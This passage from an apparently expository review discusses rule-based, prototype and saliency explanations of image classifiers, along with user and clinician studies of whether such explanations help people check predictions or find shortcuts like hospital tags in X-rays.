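A yes/no fact doesn't distinguish a close match from one that barely passes. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. They use a vision transformer that other researchers trained on pictures of the digestive tract, without changing it. It turns each picture into 196 patch vectors. They cluster the vectors from the training pictures to get a few prototypes each of normal and abnormal tissue, and they can show each prototype as a real patch.

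For each prototype, a new patch gets a similarity between 0 and 1 and a degree to which the best-fitting word applies. The evidence for a class is the average of similarity × degree over its prototypes. Suppose a patch has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two abnormal prototypes, with degrees of 0.8 and 1. The evidence for "abnormal" is (0.72 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.61. If the evidence for "normal" is 0.14, the patch counts as abnormal by a margin of 0.47. The picture counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

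For photographs taken by a swallowed capsule, the method produced 35 rules, none with more than six conditions. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random abnormal picture scores higher than a random normal one. The rules scored 0.80, and a linear classifier on the same vectors scored 0.83. On a second collection, both reached 0.99. The gaps widened when the transformer had learned from everyday photographs instead. The rules then scored 0.78 against the linear classifier's 0.84 on the first collection, and 0.94 against 0.97 on the second, so short rules depend on a network that already represents the relevant features.

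The rules also helped show what generated polyp pictures lacked, which a single quality score would not have done. An average of 124 of the 196 patches in real polyp pictures counted as abnormal, compared with 85 in generated ones, fewer than the required half. One abnormal prototype was the closest match for 10% of the patches in real polyps and for none in the generated ones.

However, the words in the rules leave out part of the computation. Scoring the 35 rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly, but the scoring uses the decimal values behind "high" and "low", which the rules don't show. Accuracy also rises when the model has more prototypes, while the rules stay the same length, so each word covers more. Each training picture has only one label, so every patch of an abnormal picture counts as abnormal, including healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this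 may bias the prototypes towards a lesion's surroundings. They leave testing with clinicians to future work.

### Five features per class

Another way to keep explanations short is to limit the number of reasons. QPM usually gives each class at most five features and adds up their activations without weights. It labels an image a gull when the gull's features have the highest total. Classes have to share features, and on ImageNet each feature serves about 100 classes, so there may be no word for what it detects. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, splits each feature into separate concepts by clustering the network's internal activations on pictures where the feature is active.

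In a test on a mixture of birds and cars, many of QPM's features served both, while MonoQPM separated the bird classes from the car classes without error, though it was given no information about which were which. The split also makes the model's uncertainty more useful. A program can turn class scores into a list of candidate labels that contains the right one at a stated rate. For a rate of 88% on ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists were only 66% as long as QPM's. An ordinary ResNet-50 still did much better on a measure of how many wrong labels remain plausible, scoring 5.5 against 16.5 for MonoQPM and 20.5 for QPM. On birds, MonoQPM slightly beat the ResNet-50, at 1.97 against 2.05.

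MonoQPM never changes the top prediction, because it finds the highest-scoring class among those that use a feature and reports that class's concept as present. If one feature responds to both hooked bills and radiator grilles, and the network mistakes a gull for a car, MonoQPM will report a grille. The split concepts help a person understand what the classes have in common, but they are weak evidence about a single photograph, since the predicted label determines which concept is reported to explain it.

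### Three facts that are each right 95% of the time

The bathroom rule takes a few seconds to read. A person who wants to rely on it has to check whether the rule is sensible and also whether its facts are right, and every fact comes from a neural network. Suppose the detectors for refrigerators, stoves and kitchen islands are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is

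0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

A single false alarm blocks the rule, so it fails for about one bathroom in seven. In a kitchen with all three objects in view, the rule applies wrongly only if all three detectors miss, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

The detectors' errors are probably not independent, because the detectors share nearly all their layers and receive the same photograph. A dark or blurred picture can mislead all of them at once. All three would be right 95% of the time if their errors always coincided and 85% of the time if they never did, so the figure of 86% is close to the worst case. For kitchens, however, if the errors always coincide, the rule wrongly applies to one in 20, which is 400 times the rate found by multiplication.

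A wrong name causes a different kind of error. Suppose the channel named "stove" really responds to wall cupboards, which usually hang near stoves. In a kitchen with a stove but open shelves instead of wall cupboards, the channel is 0. The rule about channels is still faithful, because it describes exactly what the model computes, but its translation, "there is no stove", is false. Anyone who sees the photograph can catch this. The error is harder to notice in a bathroom, where "there is no stove" is true but the channel is 0 because there are no wall cupboards. ProtoTree's short paths had the same weakness, but its users at least see a picture of each condition.

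### Rules that language models write

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures, can help write rules and check whether their conditions hold in a picture. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), such a model first lists visible properties of some training pictures. A language model then turns these properties into conditions and combines up to three of them in a rule. For a new picture, a vision-language model answers yes or no to each condition, and the probability of "yes" is the condition's score. A rule's score is the lowest score among its conditions, and a class gets the score of its best rule.

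Without training pictures, language models write rules about the subject instead of the image. Given only the name of a blood cell, the basophil, a language model proposed the condition "presence of allergic response", which no picture of a cell can show. For densely built residential areas in satellite pictures, it proposed high demand for housing. A vision-language model judged that conditions based on training pictures were present in the photographs more often. The system also relies on a vision-language model, so the test shares some of the system's weaknesses.

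Using the lowest condition score as the rule's score is optimistic. If three conditions each score 0.95, the rule also scores 0.95, which is correct only if their errors coincide completely. If the errors were independent, the score would be 0.86.

The rules also account for only part of the answer, because the final score is a weighted average of the rule score and the model's direct answer. In one example, the direct answer gives "basophil" 0.48 and another cell type 0.52. The rules give "basophil" 0.95, so with equal weights its total is 0.715. A user who reads only the winning rule misses the direct answer's share. On satellite pictures, one model was right 41% of the time without rules, 57% when the rules had a weight of 0.7, and only 48% when they had a weight of 0.9. On blood cells, even an extended version, which also checks that conditions from other classes' rules are absent, was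 right only 21% of the time, so a sensible rule on the screen would be a poor reason to trust it. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones.

*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed rule against data. A vision-language model sees three 4 by 4 Sudoku boards whose cells contain pictures, such as handwritten digits, and proposes a logical rule for correct boards. A second program trains a small network to recognise the cells under this rule, and measures how well the rule separates correct boards from corrupted ones. The vision-language model receives the result and tries again. It found a correct rule after 19 attempts for digits, 13 for letters and 9 for Japanese characters. Under this rule, two different cells in the same row, column or block can't have the same value.

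With pictures of clothes, the system produced only an incomplete rule in 20 attempts. When given the rule found on other boards, it reached an AUC of 0.87, so its small network could tell the garments apart well enough and the difficulty was in discovering the rule. Even the successes depended on a good deal of help, since the prompt supplied all five building blocks, including "same block", and Sudoku is a famous puzzle. Only "same value" requires looking at the pictures. The other four compare positions on the board and can't be wrong, whereas a rule for recognising bathrooms has no such exact parts.

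### Whether the stated reason drove the answer

Vision-language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, without using formal rules. A sentence like "the bill is yellow and hooked, so this is a gull" is easy to read, but the model may have reached its answer some other way. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in *Saliency-R1* that found inconsistencies between written reasoning and final answers, and try to trace which parts of the picture influence the answer through the words of the reasoning.

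The method applies attention rollout to the words of the reasoning. Suppose the answer gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words in the reasoning. The first word gives a weight of 0.5 to the bird's bill and 0.1 to the sky, and the second gives 0.1 to the bill and 0.5 to the sky. The bill's weight for the answer is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the sky's is 0.26. The full method also includes how much each patch raises the score of the answer's words. Maps from a simpler version, which traces single words, did well on deletion tests. Removing the top 5% of pixels reduced the model's normalised confidence in its own captions to 71%, compared with 76% for the next best method.

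For the original model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, the highest point of the map fell inside the region people had marked as relevant in only 24.5% of cases. The researchers then trained the model with a reward for placing more of the map inside that region, which raised the figure to 38.6%. The average score on general tests was also slightly higher than with the same training without this reward.

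The result is good evidence that the reward changed the maps, but weaker evidence that the written reasons became truer. Gong and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the map overlaps with the marked region, which is the same mistake as judging a tumour classifier by doctors' outlines. They also expect low scores for answers that bypass the reasoning and come straight from the picture. But the score is the share of the map inside the marked region, so it doesn't depend on how much flows through the reasoning. If almost nothing does, but half of it comes from the marked region, the score is 50%, the same as for a strong flow with the same split. Hiding or recolouring the yellow bill and checking whether the answer changes would test the stated reason more directly.

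Even a reason that led to the model's answer may misdescribe the image. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied more on text than on the image, or described details that were not in the image. A model that mistakes a straight bill for a hooked one can reason correctly from there and still name the wrong bird. A longer explanation based on the same mistake is unlikely to correct it.

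## Whether people can check a prediction or find a flaw

People use explanations of image classifiers to check single predictions and to find flaws in the classifier. A doctor with one X-ray wants to know whether to accept the label "pneumonia". An engineer about to release the classifier wants to know whether it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label describes, such as a hospital's tag on the film. Researchers have tested explanations for both uses, and the results differ between them.

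### Answers that are easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The paper's standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes" and draws one. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person ignores the answer and solves the maze unaided. Even a poor AI is useful when people can check its answers this way. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible labels, where the AI is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right,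 the two together are right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82).

A valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none. A single path is also not enough if the task changes slightly, for example to finding the nearest of three exits, because a person would then need the shortest path to each one. Most explanations of image classifiers have the same limitation, since they give reasons for one label without showing that the reasons for the other labels are worse.

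Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not make the AI's answer checkable, and the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In five, which involved mazes, trivia and other question answering, the explanation made the answer checkable and the team outperformed both. In the remaining three, the team also outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

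The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allow verification. Only three of the 29 tasks are image classification, and none of those is among the five successes, so the table supports the theory better for text than for images.

They also call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to a single decision. Someone can check a path through the maze by following it, even if an unrelated program drew it. Similarly, suppose a classifier classifies a medical image as showing a fracture, and an arrow points to a thin line that the doctor had missed. Once she sees the line, it no longer matters whether the network used it. But she has to be able to tell a fracture from the groove of a blood vessel, and an arrow can't show her that a bone is intact.

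Explanations can also help by exposing a bad reason for a prediction. If a lung cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to help rarely, because classifiers often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a label can be right even when the reason is wrong. A doctor who rejects the label also still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

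Heatmaps of polyps in the bowel may be a partial exception. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that four algorithms were more accurate when more of the heatmap covered the polyp. A doctor could therefore treat a heatmap that misses the polyp like a low confidence score, as a warning that the algorithm is more likely to be wrong. But the heatmap wouldn't show whether the polyp is benign.

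### HIVE: heatmaps against prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of explanations for image classifiers. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared two methods that produce heatmaps (Grad-CAM and BagNet) and two that produce prototypes (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). All but Grad-CAM are interpretable by design. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

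In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct:

| Pictures | Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds | BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
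| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, someone who accepted every prediction would also be right 80% of the time. People shown Grad-CAM maps would judge about 64% of its predictions correctly (0.8 × 72.4% + 0.2 × 32.8%), and people shown ProtoPNet's explanations would judge 68% correctly.

The second task made it harder to simply agree. People saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and chose the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% by guessing. When the network's own prediction for a bird was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, the figure for Grad-CAM fell to 26.4% and the figure for BagNet to 32.0%.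 (Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on wrong predictions in this task.)

They also asked people which class the network had predicted. For wrongly classified birds, people with Grad-CAM maps identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time, twice as often as they identified the true class. The maps therefore gave them some idea of what the network had predicted but didn't help them tell whether it was right. With BagNet, people identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the most red. This is apparently because the maps for the leading classes look so similar.

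On ImageNet, people did slightly worse when they knew the true label. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who knew the label favoured maps that covered the object neatly, but neat coverage is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct.

People's ratings of how similar two patches looked also had no significant relationship with the similarity scores from ProtoTree or ProtoPNet, the two prototype networks. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06. Its tree structure does not explain its poor results, since people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

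People still wanted the explanations, even though the explanations had barely helped them. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Objections to the design

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE on several grounds in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. HIVE tested only two prototype methods, on a single image dataset. It asked for graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. The rectangles around the matched patches could include parts of the bird that the network had not matched. People also saw ProtoPNet's matches without the similarity values that the network adds up.

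The last objection is serious for ProtoPNet, because nobody can follow a sum without its numbers. The complaint about ratings matters less, since choosing one of four predictions involves no rating. Davoodi and colleagues' own study uses more methods and pictures, with outlines that follow the heatmap instead of rectangles. But in one of its experiments, people choose the better of two prototypes and are told that a good one shows only relevant, identifying parts of the subject. If a network recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a prototype showing the sea would count as bad, even though it would explain the network's prediction accurately.

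HIVE also had no group that worked without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, so Kim and colleagues compared the results with guessing. HIVE therefore can't show whether explanations make a person and a classifier better together than either alone, although Fok and Weld count it as a case where they didn't. Hiding the names also removed the most natural way to check a bird prediction, which is to look up the species in a field guide. HIVE shows that non-experts can't reliably recognise errors from these explanations alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from real use, and that an ideal study would involve experts or the classifier's intended users.

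### Predicting the classifier instead of the truth

Another kind of test measures whether people learn how a classifier behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), one group studies pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and then predicts what the classifier will do with new pictures. The group sees no explanations during the test, so it has to apply what it has learned. A second group studies the same pictures and predictions without explanations. If the first group correctly predicts 75% of the classifier's outputs and the second 60%, the explanations have improved people's accuracy by a quarter.

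This design tests explanations fairly, because a person can learn how a classifier tends to behave without knowing whether any one label is right. According to Kim and colleagues, its results agree with theirs in one respect: automatic scores for heatmaps are a poor guide to how well people do with them. People may still learn very little from a heatmap that passes a deletion test.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, tested an easier skill. They showed 200 people from 21 countries heatmaps for pictures with at least two objects, such as a horse and a dog, and asked which object the model was focusing on. People could choose either object or "none of them". The maps came from models such as CLIP, which compare pictures with words and often highlight the dog even when the word is "sheep".

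Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the vectors for the words, which point in similar directions. Among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity between two CLIP vectors is 0.59. If a map depends linearly on the word's vector, then

map for "sheep" = cos θ × (map for "dog") + a remainder

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Let the vector for "dog" be (1, 0) and the vector for "sheep" (0.6, 0.8). The sheep map then contains 60% of the dog map, whether or not there is a sheep. The proposed remedy removes the shared part, (0.6, 0), and computes the map from the rest.

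With the corrected maps, people identified the target more accurately, felt more confident and trusted the maps more, and these differences were highly significant. However, the correction changes only the map. The model still compares the picture with the original word vector, so the corrected map explains a slightly different comparison. Deletion and insertion tests, which used the original vectors, mostly improved a little, so the maps probably did not become less faithful. But guessing the word behind a map doesn't show whether people can spot a wrong prediction, because a model that mistakes a dog for a sheep could still produce a map that is easy to read.

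### When people trust the less accurate model

Researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, which is much cheaper than measuring what they can do with it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. One had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that a program has altered to mislead it. The third added a step that smooths the activations in an early layer. A group of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the maps from 1 to 5:

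| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

The students put the least trust in the ordinary network, which was the most accurate classifier. Their preference was defensible, because adversarial training also makes a network much harder to mislead. The ordinary network was right only 4.8% of the time on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with about 54% for the other two. But the students did not know this, and they described the ordinary network's maps as noisy and liked maps that matched the object. Bhusal and colleagues did not ask them to predict anything or find an error, so the ratings show that the cleaner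 maps were more persuasive but not whether they were more useful.

### Trials with clinicians

Unlike HIVE's participants, doctors know what to look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 close-up photographs each. In the first phase, the doctors saw only the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they also saw which established signs of melanoma or of a mole it had detected and where. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

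Such an explanation at least partly meets Fok and Weld's condition, because a dermatologist can look at the marked region and judge whether the sign is there. But the gain was small, at less than half a photograph per doctor. Results improved for 34 doctors, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The second phase reused the photographs from the first, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The diagnosis comes from an output layer that the researchers added to an earlier concept-based classifier to improve its accuracy, so the listed signs may not have determined it.

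Repeated reading is an even bigger problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which would be a drop from about 30 errors per reader to about one. They did no second reading without the maps, so the effect of the maps can't be separated from the effect of rereading.

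A better study design compares groups that get different help. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They first tried without help. Then one group saw the AI's predictions with their probabilities, while the other also saw saliency maps and relevance scores for regions of the face. The support had little effect on diagnostic performance overall. Clinicians found it especially useful when it agreed with their own reasoning.

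*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations through examples or concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Heatmaps were more often associated with better opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. This roughly fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a doctor can check a named sign more easily than a bright region. But the evidence is weak. Ud Din and colleagues call the field "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians, such as the one with three radiologists, as having a high risk of bias.

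### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

An engineer looking for a shortcut in a classifier needs to know what the classifier relies on, not whether one label is right, so the explanation's faithfulness matters a great deal. Fok and Weld agree that explanations may be more useful for this purpose.

In the best-known success, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to an older type of classifier and found that it recognised many horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. They also used a program to group the heatmaps by similarity, so that an unusual strategy shows up as a separate group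 without anyone looking through thousands of maps.

The tag was easy to find because 20% of the horse pictures had one. Somebody who looks at ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 2% of the pictures had one, the chance would be 18%.

Hospital markers are a similar case. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which of two hospital systems a chest X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could predict the disease well by recognising the hospital. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

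During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2020 that such networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps for the networks highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

LIME's explanations also helped in an experiment by its developers, Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions on ten pictures to 27 students who knew about machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the pictures included a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow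 labelled "husky", so the shortcut was fairly easy to guess even without explanations.

In all these cases, the shortcut was visible in a specific part of the image. The X-ray researchers also had a reason to look for a shortcut, and the horse researchers could edit pictures to confirm theirs.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such advantages. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut was tied to a single class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty included the tag.

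The test of whether a network had learned the shortcut used pictures that had no tag and that the network did not assign to the tagged class. The score was the proportion that switched to that class when the tag was added, so 180 out of 200 would give 0.9. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one with scores below 0.1 for all the shortcuts counted as normal.

The researchers then measured the similarity of saliency maps on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

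| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tagged picture: map and tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged picture: map and tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged picture: maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps mark the tag when the network relies on it. But the second row is nearly as high, although the normal network doesn't use the tag. An engineer who sees a bright tag on the map could therefore reject a good network. Adding and removing the tag, as the researchers do for their own score, is a much better test.

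The last row represents an engineer who happens to look only at untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers are less clear, because by their own rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike. For three of the four methods, the shortcut did change the maps of untagged pictures. But an engineer normally has only one network, with no version trained without the shortcut to compare it with.

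Blurring was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A saliency map can highlight the background but can't show that the network relies on its sharpness. The same is probably true of many real shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network, studied by Badgeley and colleagues, that relied on the type of scanner, which nobody could point to in the image.

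TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, with fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's scores did not differ significantly between the shortcut network and the normal one.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew which shortcuts were possible and some did not. These are the median answers for networks that relied on a shortcut:

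| Explanation | Not told of shortcuts | Told of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV scores rejected the bad networks. People who had saliency maps did not reject the networks, even when they knew about the possible shortcuts.

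Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They first criticise the similarity measure, which in an artificial example gave 1.000 to a heatmap that marked a known shortcut perfectly and 0.965 to a heatmap of pure noise. They therefore replaced the human viewer with a second network, which learned to tell from a single explanation whether the classifier it explained relied on a shortcut. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 classifiers with each shortcut and 100 without it, and kept 30 of each group for testing.

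The second network was right 80% of the time from heatmaps when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% by guessing. It was right more often from influential training pictures, at 80% to 89%. It was still right 59% to 69% of the time from heatmaps of pictures that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class.

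This shows that a shortcut leaves traces in the explanations of ordinary pictures. But the second network learned from labelled examples of classifiers with the shortcut it had to detect, and engineers need to know what the shortcut is to produce such examples. They can't yet use this method to find shortcuts nobody suspects.

### Pictures that would get a different label

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that gets a different label. A program looks for a new picture x′ that minimises

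(class error of x′ for the new label) + λ × (squared distance between x and x′)

while a generative network, trained on many real pictures, keeps the result realistic. Without that restriction, the program would often find invisible noise that changes the label and tells a viewer nothing.

Suppose a COVID-19 score equals 3 × (brightness of a text marker) + 1 × (density of a lung shadow) − 2, and a positive score means "infected". A picture with marker brightness 0 and shadow density 1 scores −1. The smallest change that brings the score to zero raises the marker brightness by 0.3 and the shadow density by 0.1. A viewer who compares the two pictures will mainly see that the marker is brighter in the second, which a saliency map could not have shown. Counterfactual images like this one can also show changes that have no definite location, such as a blurred background or a different colour balance.

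DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained a generator on the COVID-19 data to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but also text markers and the brightness near the edges of the image. Because the generator learned from the data and not from the classifier, its pictures showed which features a classifier could use. The researchers needed the saliency maps and the tests at other hospitals to argue that the networks did use them.

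In later work on skin cancer, DeGrave and other colleagues made counterfactual images for five classifiers and asked two dermatologists to describe how the versions each classifier scored as more benign differed from those it scored as more malignant. The dermatologists found some signs that they use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also found that the classifiers responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heatmap would not easily have shown either of these, and the dermatologists did not have to suspect them beforehand.

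This is an advantage over TCAV and planted tags, but the pictures need checking. A generator trained on real photographs tends to change properties together if they usually occur together. If malignant lesions in its training data are both darker and redder, it may change both color and darkness even though the classifier responds only to darkness. Researchers can find out which property matters by editing one at a time and running the classifier again. The generator may also miss a shortcut that it can't reproduce well, so finding nothing suspicious in the pictures does not show that a classifier is sound.

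### Whether models that are interpretable by design do better

HIVE found no clear advantage for models that are interpretable by design when people judged single predictions. On birds, BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people reject wrong predictions somewhat more often than Grad-CAM did. When people chose among four predictions, Grad-CAM did best when the network was right, and ProtoTree came last. Small gaps mean little because the forms of explanation differ so much. The dermatologists' results suggest that whether experts can check the named signs matters more than whether the model was built to use them.

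There is no comparable experiment for shortcuts, because Adebayo and colleagues and Cardozo and colleagues tested only post-hoc explanations. Some single cases are encouraging, such as BagNet's use of patches showing fingers as evidence for "tench". An engineer who finds such a patch knows exactly how much it added to the score, which no saliency map in Adebayo's study could guarantee. A concept bottleneck can make a shortcut just as plain if the shortcut is a named concept, such as "water" for a boat. But if information about the shortcut leaks into the decimals of a "red wing" score, the list of concepts will look sensible and the engineer will have less reason to search.
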